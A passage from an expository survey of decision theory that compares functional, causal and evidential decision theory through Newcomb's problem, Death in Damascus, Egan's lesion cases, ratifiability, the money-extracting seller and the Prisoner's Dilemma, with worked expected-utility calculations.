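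Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that in most cases the supposition need not be impossible. "If my decision procedure recommended one box" can be about whichever procedure the agent has, just as "if the winning number were seven" is about whichever number wins. She might have had a different procedure, so the supposition describes something possible. The predictor would then have examined a woman with that other procedure and would probably have filled the box. On this reading, the supposition is impossible only for an agent who is certain which function she runs and would remain certain of it whatever it recommended. Such certainty is rare in people, though a program that can read its own code might have it. Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, thinks the difficulty can be solved even then.

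With the repair, the theory would lose its most ambitious applications. If a stranger on the far side of the universe happened to compute the same function as the agent, supposing that the agent had a different procedure would not change what the stranger does. The repair also makes the theory less of a rival to causal decision theory. A two-boxer can accept that she would probably be rich if she had had a different procedure when the predictor examined her, while denying that this is the choice she faces.

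### Which predictions depend on the agent's function?

The derivation above assumed that the predictor's forecast depends on F. Sjölander derived two-boxing from a model with no arrow from the act to the prediction, while functional decision theorists derive one-boxing from a model with an arrow from F to the prediction. Both conclusions depend mostly on which arrows the model includes. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a method for discovering dependencies like the one on F from observation, whereas statisticians have methods for discovering causal ones.

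Kocurek notes how little they say about what a decision algorithm is. The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagined a foreign calculator that works just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might compute the same function as ours and display the answer differently, or it might compute a different function. Which it does seems to depend on what the minus sign means in that country. It would be strange if what an agent ought to do depended on such conventions.

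In Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, set in a town of Norwegians and Italians, the predictor may rely on bowling scores or library records and never consider how anybody reasons. Such a forecast probably doesn't contain a model of the agent's decision function. If it doesn't, the correlation between forecast and choice is like the one between smoking and the gene, and a functional decision theorist should take both boxes even if the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time. If the predictor gradually adds facts about how the agent thinks, there must be some point at which she should switch to taking one box.

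MacAskill thought it arbitrary that so much should depend on whether a predictor or a mere physical process produced the correlation. A defender can reply that dependence comes in degrees, since a rough model of an agent's reasoning partly tracks what she would decide. This makes the switch to one-boxing less mysterious, because she should take one box if setting F differently would change the probability of the million by more than 0.001. But she needs some way to tell how much of the predictor's accuracy comes from modelling her reasoning and how much comes from her bowling.

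### Accepting a loss that one can see

Critics have also looked for cases in which following functional decision theory is plainly a mistake. In one of Schwarz's examples, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

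MacAskill's example has higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in either. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she explained that she had predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't set an example to anyone.

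A functional decision theorist reasons that if her function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. The expected cost of going left is then 10⁻²⁴ times the value of her life, which is less than $100 unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. So she takes the left box even though she can see the bomb.

Her defenders reply that such a person almost never faces this situation. Among a trillion trillion people who would go left, about one will see the bomb, and the rest save $100. They can add that always taking the sure gain can also leave you with less money. Suppose a good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 or lose $1, but he will pay only if he foresees that you would pay if you lost. You gain 50 cents on average if you would pay and nothing if you would refuse, even though refusing saves you a dollar once you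 have lost the toss.

These are good reasons for wanting to be someone who goes left. MacAskill and Schwarz could accept them and still say what Parfit said about the drug, that a useful disposition can lead to an irrational act. The harm from going left is also much harder to ignore than the loss of a thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. Gauthier's later principle is a middle position. An agent who follows it pays the driver and leaves the thousand dollars when she can see the million, but she goes right when she sees the bomb and pays the blackmailer his dollar, because in those two cases her disposition has left her worse off than she would have been without it. The drawback is that a good blackmailer will foresee that she will pay.

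Schwarz also doubts that functional decision theorists do better overall. In "Procreation", a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist unhappily than not exist. So under functional decision theory he should have children, and he ends up with a worse life than a causal decision theorist would.

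A defender of functional decision theory can object that the example is rigged, since the father follows that theory whatever theory the son follows. If father and son always followed the same theory, a son who followed causal decision theory would be less likely to be born. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't give the son any better reason to have children, because he already exists.

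Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes people for how they decide rather than for what they decide or would decide. A theory isn't at fault if its followers do badly because a demon punishes anyone who follows it. Schwarz replies that how well a theory does depends on how we measure success. Someone already facing the blackmailer does better by paying, but someone known to refuse may do better over a whole lifetime. If we measure success over a lifetime, people could also get many of the benefits of being known to refuse by changing what they want. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit has a causal reason to refuse, and blackmailers will avoid him too.

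### The chooser who may be a simulation

One argument for taking one box requires neither a new decision theory nor an earlier commitment. As Neal suggested, someone facing a nearly perfect predictor may suspect that she is a simulation he is running. The table shows the real chooser's winnings. We again assume that she wants these to be as large as possible, whether she is the real chooser or the simulation.

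| Who she is, and what the other one does | She takes one box | She takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and the simulation took one | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Real, and the simulation took both | $0 | $1,000 |
| Simulated, and the real one will take one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Simulated, and the real one will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box costs $1,000 in each of the first two rows and gains $1,000,000 in each of the last two. Neither act dominates, so she has to weigh the rows by s, her credence that she is the simulation. This gives the earlier result that one-boxing has the higher U when s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

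Neal sets s at one half because there is one real chooser and one simulation, and the chooser can't tell which she is. The U of one-boxing is then $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing, however accurate the simulation is. The difference in V is $999,000 × r, which for a nearly perfect predictor is about twice the difference in U. Neal explains that U measures the effect of one chooser's decision, while V also includes the good news that the other probably decided the same way.

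He concludes that people's attraction to one-boxing with a nearly perfect predictor is no evidence for evidential decision theory, because causal decision theory also recommends taking one box if such accuracy requires a simulation.

The argument depends on Neal's functionalist view of consciousness. If a simulation could behave like the agent without having any experiences, she would know from her own experiences that she was not the simulation. But she need not be sure of Neal's view. If her credence in it is f, and she would be certain that she is real if it were false, then s is f/2, and one-boxing has the higher U when f is above about 0.002.

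What the simulation wants matters more. If she would not care about the real chooser's money after learning that she was simulated, she should decide as if she were real, and taking both boxes has the higher U. Neal thinks this indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation and the real chooser have nearly the same thoughts and neither can rule out being the other.

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. Suppose every version of the agent takes one box with the same probability, p. The real chooser's average winnings are highest when p is about 0.99983, where they exceed a million dollars by eight cents. Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated choosers must count as one person who always makes the same choice. The result is less of a problem for functional decision theory, in which the function's output could be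 the probability p, with each version then choosing at random according to p.

Neal admits that one could exclude this case from Newcomb's problem, because the agent no longer knows that the boxes were filled before she chose. He also stipulates that participants in the problem do not care what anyone else receives, so a simulation who wants the real chooser to be rich meets this condition only if the two count as the same person. A two-boxer can accept Neal's calculation and still take both boxes whenever she is sure that she is the one who will get the money.

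## When choosing an act is evidence against it

In Newcomb's problem, however confident a causal decision theorist becomes that she will take both boxes, the U of taking both stays $1,000 higher than the U of taking only one. In some other problems, growing more confident that she will perform an act gives her evidence that a different act would be better, and the same thing happens when she turns to that act. Gibbard and Harper described such a problem themselves, and critics have since used it in some of the best arguments against their theory.

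### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he will come for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks at his door. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. The story is older than decision theory, and *Death in Damascus*, a web page about the problem, traces one version to Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*.

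Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance using very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if he is in the city named in the book, and he knows all this.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose the predictions are 99 per cent accurate. If p is the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that the appointment is there is

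q = 0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p).

His choice doesn't change the book. He would survive in Aleppo if the appointment is in Damascus, and in Damascus if it is in Aleppo, so

U(Aleppo) = 1 − q

U(Damascus) = q

U(Damascus) − U(Aleppo) = 0.98 × (2p − 1).

Staying in Damascus is better when p is above one half, and going to Aleppo is better when p is below it. If he is 90 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo, q is 0.892, and staying has a U of 0.892 against 0.108 for going. If that makes him 90 per cent sure that he will stay instead, the two values swap. They are equal only when he thinks he is as likely to go as to stay.

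By contrast, V is 0.01 for each city whatever p is, so an evidentialist may go to either and expects to die whichever they choose.

Gibbard and Harper thought the strangeness lay in the case, not the theory, and that rational choice may be unstable in a case like this. That seems a fair answer here because the two cities are equally dangerous, so the theory can't be faulted for recommending the wrong one. The answer is less satisfying when one of the acts looks like a plain mistake.

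### Egan's counterexamples

Andy Egan described two such cases in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). In one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer to live in a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he doesn't want to die.

Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, his own death −100, and leaving the button alone 0. He thinks he probably won't press it, and his credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.05. Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so

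U(press) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

and he should press. But if his credence that he is a psychopath would be 0.9 given that he presses, then V(press) = 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. Egan expected nearly everyone to agree that Paul should leave the button alone.

In the other case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She is a good shot, and killing him would be very good for her, but missing would be a disaster. She knows that a certain brain lesion makes people attempt murder and makes their hands shake when they do. Most people who shoot have the lesion and miss. Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit him. Shooting therefore has the higher U, even though deciding to shoot would give her a reason to expect to miss.

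Others had noticed this kind of case before Egan. Fusco credits Reed Richter with anticipating the examples in the 1980s, and Gibbard published one in 1992. In Gibbard's example, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the same gene makes people reckless enough to smoke despite knowing this. Someone who decides to smoke has reason to think smoking will harm her, and someone who decides to abstain has reason to think it wouldn't.

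Egan argued that causal decision theory goes wrong by making an agent hold fixed her initial views about what her acts would cause. He proposed that she use the views she will have once she has acted, but by the collapse lemma, expected utility calculated with those views is just V. This is awkward for Egan, who accepts that the causal theory is right about Newcomb's problem.

Some defenders deny that the cases raise a new difficulty. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* contends that Egan judges the theory by a description of the situation inconsistent with the one the theory used. But the paper concedes that the theory can recommend acts that look worse once the agent has decided on them, and that this causes problems for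 forming an intention to act.

That concession marks a real difference from Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer's own theory never gives her a reason to change her mind. If Paul decides to press and then recalculates U with his new credences, pressing comes out worse than not pressing. He can therefore complain about the advice to press without relying on evidential decision theory.

### How deliberation settles

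James Joyce replied to Egan in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). William Harper, Gibbard's co-author, sets out Joyce's figures in a review of the debate, *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022). In the example, you have a gun aimed at a despot called Alfred and no scruples about killing him. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has the lesion. Eight in ten people with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. One in ten people without it can, and they always hit.

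At the start your credence that you have the lesion is 0.2, so

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

and not shooting has a U of 0. But out of 100 people, 16 shoot with the lesion and 8 shoot without it, so two thirds of those who shoot have it. Of the 76 who hold their fire, only 4 have it. The news that shooting has the higher U inclines you to shoot, and that inclination is itself evidence of the lesion. If s is your credence that you will shoot, then

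P(lesion) = 2/3 × s + 1/19 × (1 − s)

U(shoot) = 10 − 40 × P(lesion).

| Credence that you will shoot | Credence that you have the lesion | U(shoot) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 7.89 |
| 0.24 (the start) | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | −4.39 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −16.67 |

Joyce says an agent shouldn't act on her first calculation, because she should act on her utilities only if they reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Someone who shoots as soon as she gets the answer 2 is like a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she already holds. She should update her credence in the lesion, recalculate U, and repeat until her credence stops changing. That happens only when her credence is 0.25 and both acts have a U of 0.

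Skyrms studied deliberation of this kind in the 1980s, and in an appendix to Harper's chapter he proves that it reaches the balancing point in any problem with the same structure as Death in Damascus. He assumes only that the agent's credences change smoothly and that she always becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act has the higher U. Her credence in an act then falls when it is above the balancing point and rises when it is below, so it keeps getting closer to that point.

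An agent who moves in jumps may overshoot the balancing point. In the crudest case, she becomes certain of whichever act looks better, finds that the other now looks better, becomes certain of that one, and alternates forever. Skyrms shows that she too reaches the balancing point if she notices the cycle and shortens her jumps each time it repeats, for example by half.

Sona Ghosh ran Joyce's problem on a computer for the same chapter. Under one rule for updating, the credence in shooting settled at 0.321 after 164 rounds. Under another, which John Nash had used in game theory, it ended up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.86 until Ghosh introduced the shorter jumps. In her runs, the instability also depended on the agent's starting point. An agent whose credence in the lesion starts at 0.7 becomes certain that she won't shoot, and her credence in the lesion falls to 0.34. That is still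 above 0.25, so not shooting has the higher U and she has no reason to reconsider.

### What to do at the balancing point

Arntzenius, who wanted agents never to foresee regretting their decisions, tentatively suggested that a "mixed decision" is a set of credences about one's own acts at the end of deliberation. Decision theory would then judge the rationality of those credences, not of the acts. This avoids telling Mary to shoot, but it leaves her 32 per cent confident that she will fire her rifle, with no advice about whether she should.

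Joyce's answer is more definite. Both acts have the same U once you have taken all the evidence into account, so you may shoot, not shoot, or let a random device decide with any probability you like.

Many people will still feel that shooting is wrong. Joyce gives this feeling little weight, because psychologists have found for more than fifty years that people make systematic mistakes about choices and often stick to them on reflection. Harper adds that scruples about killing may influence the judgement even when we are supposed to set them aside for the story. This may be true in the case of Mary and Paul, but it is less convincing for Gibbard's smoker, who threatens nobody else's life.

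Another objection is that you will regret shooting. Once you have decided to shoot, your credence in the lesion should apparently rise to two thirds, which lowers the U of shooting to −16.67. Joyce answers that you know the decision cannot give you the lesion, so at the balancing point you don't fully trust the beliefs this regret would be based on.

Whether that is a good answer depends on how people make the final choice. If the lesion works only through inclinations you have already noticed and allowed for, as the tickle defence holds, then you learn nothing new by picking an act, your credence stays at 0.25, and you have nothing to regret. But if the lesion also affects which act people pick when the two seem equally good, most of those who pick shooting will miss. Your credence should then be two thirds, even though your decision didn't cause the lesion.

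### Ratifiable acts

A different response is to require that an agent's choice be *ratifiable*. Jeffrey suggested that an agent should choose for the person she expects to be once she has chosen. In causal terms, an act is ratifiable if it still has the highest U supposing she has decided on it.

In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because it has the higher U whatever the agent has decided. In Joyce's problem, neither act is ratifiable. The top and bottom rows of the table show that shooting has the higher U when the agent is sure she won't shoot and the lower U when she is sure she will. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus.

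Defenders of the requirement therefore add *mixed acts*, in which the agent uses a random device to choose. If the man can toss a coin whose result Death's predictor could not foresee, deciding to toss it gives him no reason to prefer either city. In Joyce's problem, the ratifiable mixed act is to use a device that fires with probability 9/28, or about 0.32, provided that using the device is no further evidence about the lesion.

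Egan had once been tempted by ratifiability as a way to rescue the causal theory. A case from the philosopher Anil Gupta changed his mind. Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of the way various lesions are distributed, people who smoke cigars would generally be better off with cigarettes and worst off not smoking. People who smoke cigarettes would be better off with cigars and, again, worst off not smoking. Non-smokers are best off as they are. Some invented payoffs fit this description:

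| | She has the cigar smokers' lesion | She has the cigarette smokers' lesion | She has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigars | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Cigarettes | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| No smoking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each choice is a nearly certain sign of the matching column, not smoking is the only ratifiable act. Yet on these payoffs it brings her about 1, while either kind of smoking brings her about 5. Suppose she finds herself deciding on cigars. She then has a good reason to switch to cigarettes, and then perhaps to switch back. But her decision is also excellent evidence that not smoking would be the worst of the three acts for her, so it would be absurd for her to give up smoking because that is the only decision she could stick to.

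Harper replies that Samantha could mix cigars and cigarettes. If she tosses a coin to choose between them and thinks the two lesions equally likely, cigars and cigarettes each have a U of 7.5, and not smoking has a U of about 0. The mixture is ratifiable, so requiring ratifiability no longer leads her to give up smoking. The reply works only if she has a suitable randomizing device and using it isn't a sign of some further condition. Without the device, the requirement still wrongly leads her to give up smoking.

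Gibbard had doubts about mixed acts even when a device is available, calling them only "weakly" self-ratifying. An agent who adopts the mixed act will think its prospects are as good as any alternative's, but no better, since they all have equal U at the balancing point. So expected utility gives her no reason to choose the mixture over simply shooting.

The same tension exists in game theory. In a game where one player wins whatever the other loses, the standard solution may be for each player to randomise with particular probabilities. If the man and Death were playing such a game, each should choose a city by tossing a fair coin, and neither could gain by learning that the other was doing so. But a man who is sure that Death is tossing a coin has the same chance of survival in either city, so he has no reason to toss one himself. Gibbard thought what mattered was that each player have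 the right beliefs about what the other will do, and he found it strange to demand that they also randomise.

Joyce went further and argued that the equal utilities at the balancing point already take ratifiability into account. Each is an average of the utilities the act would have given each decision the agent might make, weighted by her credence that she will make it. Let a be her credence that she will decide to shoot, b that she will use the device, and c that she will hold her fire. For shooting to have a U of 0,

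−16.67 × a + 0 × b + 7.89 × c = 0.

Ghosh wrote down the matching equations for the other two options and solved them by computer. The solution was b = 1, so the agent would have to be certain of choosing the device even though all three options have the same U. Harper found this surprising and took it as a reason to keep exploring ratifiability.

The result looks like a rounding error. The device shoots with probability 9/28, so its equation is the one above multiplied by 9/28 and adds no constraint. Many other answers satisfy all three equations, for example a = 0.09, b = 0.72 and c = 0.19. Ghosh notes that one of her two programs gave a range of solutions when she changed a number in its thirteenth decimal place. Joyce's conditions therefore don't favour the device, and Gibbard's objection stands.

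### Paying for a coin

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed supposed that the man in Damascus has no coin but can pay to use one whose result Death cannot predict. The coin would give him an even chance of living, and without it he will almost certainly die. Ahmed pointed out that under causal decision theory the man should refuse, however low the price, and called this absurd.

The refusal follows from the earlier figures. Using the coin has a U of 0.5 minus its price. Damascus has a U of q and Aleppo has a U of 1 − q, so at least one city always has a U of 0.5 or more, which is higher than the coin's U at any price above zero. The coin has a V of 0.5 minus its price, while each city has a V of 0.01, so an evidentialist would give up nearly half the value of his life to use the coin.

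Joyce's reply, which Harper quotes, is that the man is sure he will die in whichever city he picks and sure he would live in the other. Going to the other city would be much better than tossing a coin, but he can't tell which city that is until he has picked one. At the balancing point he therefore gives himself an even chance of living in each. The coin offers the same chance, so if he bought it he would be paying for something he already has.

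Joyce agrees that the man should pay in a slightly different situation. Suppose he can pay now to let a coin toss decide where he travels, instead of facing Death's predictor later. He can then foresee his later choice and prevent it. If he doesn't pay, he will pick a city and almost certainly die there, so paying has the higher U.

The reply is consistent, but it is hard for the man to accept. He gives each city an even chance of saving him, yet he is 99 per cent sure that he will die if he doesn't buy the coin. Two-boxers also do what their theory recommends while expecting a poor result, but a two-boxer with her $1,000 can still say that taking one box would have brought her less. The man who turns down the coin, by contrast, will think that both the coin and the other city would have been better as soon as he knows which city he has picked.

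Levinstein and Soares take Ahmed's case to show that causal decision theory considers too narrow a range of dependency hypotheses, and they use the case to motivate functional decision theory. Joyce's arguments instead led Harper, who had defended ratifiability for decades, to consider giving it up as a constraint on rational choice. But he still wouldn't be willing to pick either city if the predictor were perfect, and he finds it hard to dismiss the fact that buying the coin is ratifiable.

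### A seller who profits from causalists

In the coin case, the causal decision theorist forgoes a chance he could have bought. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which he hands over money he could have kept.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. They both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

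Whichever box he buys, it holds the $3 with probability 0.25. On average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25,

and the seller gains the same amount. An evidentialist therefore buys nothing.

The causal decision theorist knows that his choice can't change what is in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, the first box and the second box. The first box is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the probability that it holds money is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. The U of buying that box is at least

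0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Not buying has a U of $0, so he buys. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

Continuing to deliberate doesn't help the buyer as it helped Mary. At her balancing point, not shooting was as good as shooting, so Joyce could at least permit her not to shoot. When the buyer is equally inclined to buy either of two boxes that look alike to him, each still has a U of at least $0.50, and the theory forbids him to buy neither.

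Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. He knows he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average, so on Monday paying the $0.20 has higher U than not paying. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

### Can the buyer escape?

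One defence is that a causal decision theorist would be unpredictable. But he would have to be completely unpredictable, because the seller can adjust the prize to her accuracy. If she is right only 51 per cent of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still thinks that one of them is worth at least $1.01, while the box he buys is worth about $0.99 on average. People are more predictable than this defence requires. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, which by October 2020 had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. And if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with the source code can predict him perfectly.

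He might toss a coin to choose between the boxes. Causal decision theory permits this when the boxes have equal U, but never requires it. The seller can also discourage it by watching him and emptying both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing the coin would then *cause* him to lose his dollar, so choosing without the coin has higher U and he becomes predictable again.

Ratifiability gives him no guidance in the original sale because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he decides on one box, the other looks better. If he decides to buy nothing, the seller probably foresaw that and filled both boxes, so buying one looks better. He could make a ratifiable choice by flipping an unpredictable coin, but the seller can prevent this by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise.

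The causal decision theorist could reply that it is unfair to expect his choices on Monday and Tuesday to be consistent, since in Newcomb's problem he would pay to become a one-boxer before the predictor examined him and would take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in that case he loses his influence over the prediction between the two choices. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller had already made her prediction on Sunday. He could avoid the certain loss by following on Tuesday the plan he would have chosen on Monday. That wouldn't help if the seller skipped the Monday offer, since buying a box would still have the higher U.

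Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" also involves a sequence of decisions, adding a bet on whether the prediction was right to the usual choice of boxes. The bet can bring back the instability of Death in Damascus. Suppose the agent wins a large sum if the predictor was wrong about her. The more confident she is that she will take both boxes, the more she expects that he predicted this, and the better it looks to take one and prove him wrong. If she leans towards one box, taking both looks better. Neal argues that nobody could set up this version without fantastic means such as simulating the agent's thoughts. He accepts that causal decision theory may then be unstable, but thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. This objection is weaker against the seller case, because the seller's predictions need to be only slightly better than chance.

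A causal decision theorist who wants to keep the dollar may have to change how he handles uncertainty. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, combines the deliberational approach with Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, which lets an agent give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer who has several sets of credences instead of one. On one set the first box is probably empty, and on another the second is. He judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, so each box looks like a bad buy and he keeps his money. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that is $1,000 better on every set of credences.

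This looks like the best repair for someone who wants to keep taking both boxes. It gives up the idea that a rational agent always has a single credence in each state, which the definition of U depended on. Oesterheld and Conitzer count that as a substantial change to the theory, and they call their case a "devastating counterexample" to the orthodox version. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can say that she never had a chance at the million. That excuse is weaker here, because the buyer started with a dollar and could have kept it.

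## Two players who think alike

Newcomb's problem keeps its structure if a second chooser replaces the predictor. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players who can't communicate each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The name comes from a story in which police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can cooperate by staying silent, which helps the other, or defect by informing on him. The table gives your payoffs, and the other player faces the same table.

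| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Each player cares only about her own payoff. Defecting is better by 1 in each column, so it dominates. Yet each player gets 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate.

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with a prize of 3 in place of the million and a bonus of 1 in place of the thousand. You get the prize if the other player cooperates, which you can't affect, and you get the bonus if you defect. Let r be the probability that the other player chooses as you do, given either choice. Then

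V(cooperate) = 3 × r

V(defect) = 4 × (1 − r) + 1 × r = 4 − 3 × r.

Cooperating has the higher V when r is above 2/3. For U, let c be your credence that the other player will cooperate:

U(cooperate) = 3 × c

U(defect) = 4 × c + 1 × (1 − c) = 3 × c + 1.

Defecting has a U that is higher than cooperating's by 1, however alike the players are. The threshold for V is well above the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because the bonus is a third of the prize here, rather than a thousandth as it was there.

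### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

By the late 1970s, several people had noticed the connection between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. Nozick's original paper included a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, and Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper observed in their 1978 paper that psychological twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma each face a Newcomb problem. One twin's cooperation is evidence that the other cooperates, but doesn't cause it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) lists Gibbard and Harper among those who think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself.

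Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that the two problems differ only in "inessential trappings". In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Lewis then starts from Newcomb's problem and relaxes the condition for getting the million until it matches the dilemma:

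- I get my million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand.
- The prediction needn't come before my choice. It could come at the same time or afterwards, provided that my choice has no effect on it.
- Nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that my million depends on some process whose outcome could justify one.
- That process could be a replica of me in a replica of my situation. I get my million if and only if the replica leaves his thousand.
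- The replica can be a poor one. Another person in the same situation will do, if her choice is some guide to mine.

The other person in the last step is the other prisoner.

Lewis averages the probability of a match given that the agent takes the thousand and the probability of a match given that he leaves it, so the two need not be equal. If b is the bonus divided by the prize, V is higher for leaving the thousand when this average exceeds (1 + b)/2. This threshold is 0.5005 for Newcomb's sums and 2/3 for the table above.

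Neal points out that a predictor's average accuracy can hide a large difference between its accuracy for one-boxers and for two-boxers. Suppose it is right about 20 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers, for an average of 0.55. V is then $200,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Neal wonders whether every evidentialist would leave the $1,000 behind while 80 per cent sure that the opaque box is empty. He thinks people would be more willing to cooperate in the equivalent dilemma than to take one box here, so the two problems may affect ordinary people differently even if they are the same for rational choosers.

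Lewis concluded that people who favor one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem and people who favor cooperating with a like-minded partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma hold the same view, as do those who favor two-boxing and defecting. He thought it was rational to take both boxes and to defect, however certain the partners were that they would choose alike. He also used the argument to answer people who dismiss Newcomb's Problem as too far-fetched to teach them anything, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

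Prisoner's dilemmas are common, but maximizing V and maximizing U lead to different choices only when the players are similar enough, given the stakes. Lewis accepted this. He said that everyone should agree on defecting when the players are too dissimilar or the bonus is too large, though he was still willing to call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem.

### Objections to treating them as one

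Sobel replied in 1985 that even when a player is nearly certain that both will choose alike, only some dilemmas are Newcomb problems, depending on why she is certain. Suppose you are 98 per cent sure that you will cooperate, because you gave your word, and 98 per cent sure that the other player will cooperate, for reasons unrelated to yours. The probability of a match is then 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 96 per cent. But your choice is no evidence about hers. She is 98 per cent likely to cooperate whatever you do, so V is 3.94 for defecting and 2.94 for cooperating.

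This example is a good reason not to read r as the overall chance of a match. It is a weaker objection to Lewis, who averages the probabilities of a match given each choice. Here those probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, which average 0.5, so Lewis would also say that V and U agree. He and Sobel differ mainly about whether to call such a case a Newcomb problem.

*Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (Sobel 1991) argued that, just as only some prisoners' dilemmas are Newcomb problems, only some Newcomb problems are prisoners' dilemmas. A Newcomb problem is a dilemma only if the predictor and the chooser both prefer the result in which she takes one box as predicted to the one in which she takes both as predicted. The usual story gives the predictor no such preference.

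José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that the likeness Lewis needs would destroy the dilemma. He argued that a player in a real dilemma has to take all four results seriously. If she is highly confident that the other player is a replica of her, she can ignore the two results in which they choose differently, so she faces a different problem. But Lewis doesn't need high confidence. With r at 0.7, V already favours cooperating in the table above, and the players still choose differently three times in ten. The objection also applies to Newcomb's own story, where a good predictor makes two of the four results very unlikely. Most two-boxers think the chooser should still consider those two results.

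Bermúdez also argued that the dilemma belongs to game theory, where each player reasons about another reasoner, while Newcomb's predictor only responds to the chooser. Neal dismisses this as a dispute about terminology, since the distinction doesn't tell either player what to do. Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, also rejects equating the two problems, including Lewis's description of the dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side.

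### A partner who has never studied you

Neal agrees that V and U can conflict in the dilemma. But he thinks the dilemma is closer to his impersonal problem, where one prediction covers a whole population, than to the standard problem. His players are two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each has arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000, and each can secretly replace that payment with $1,000 to herself. Nobody has examined Alice in particular. Sue's choice may be some guide to Alice's, but it is an equally good guide to the choice of any other embezzler of the same type.

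Alice's own choice tells her about Sue only by telling her about people like them, and it is a single observation. Suppose she already knows as much about such people as if she had watched n of them, half of whom cooperated. On Neal's model, her credence that Sue cooperates is

(n/2 + 1) / (n + 1) if Alice cooperates

(n/2) / (n + 1) if Alice defects.

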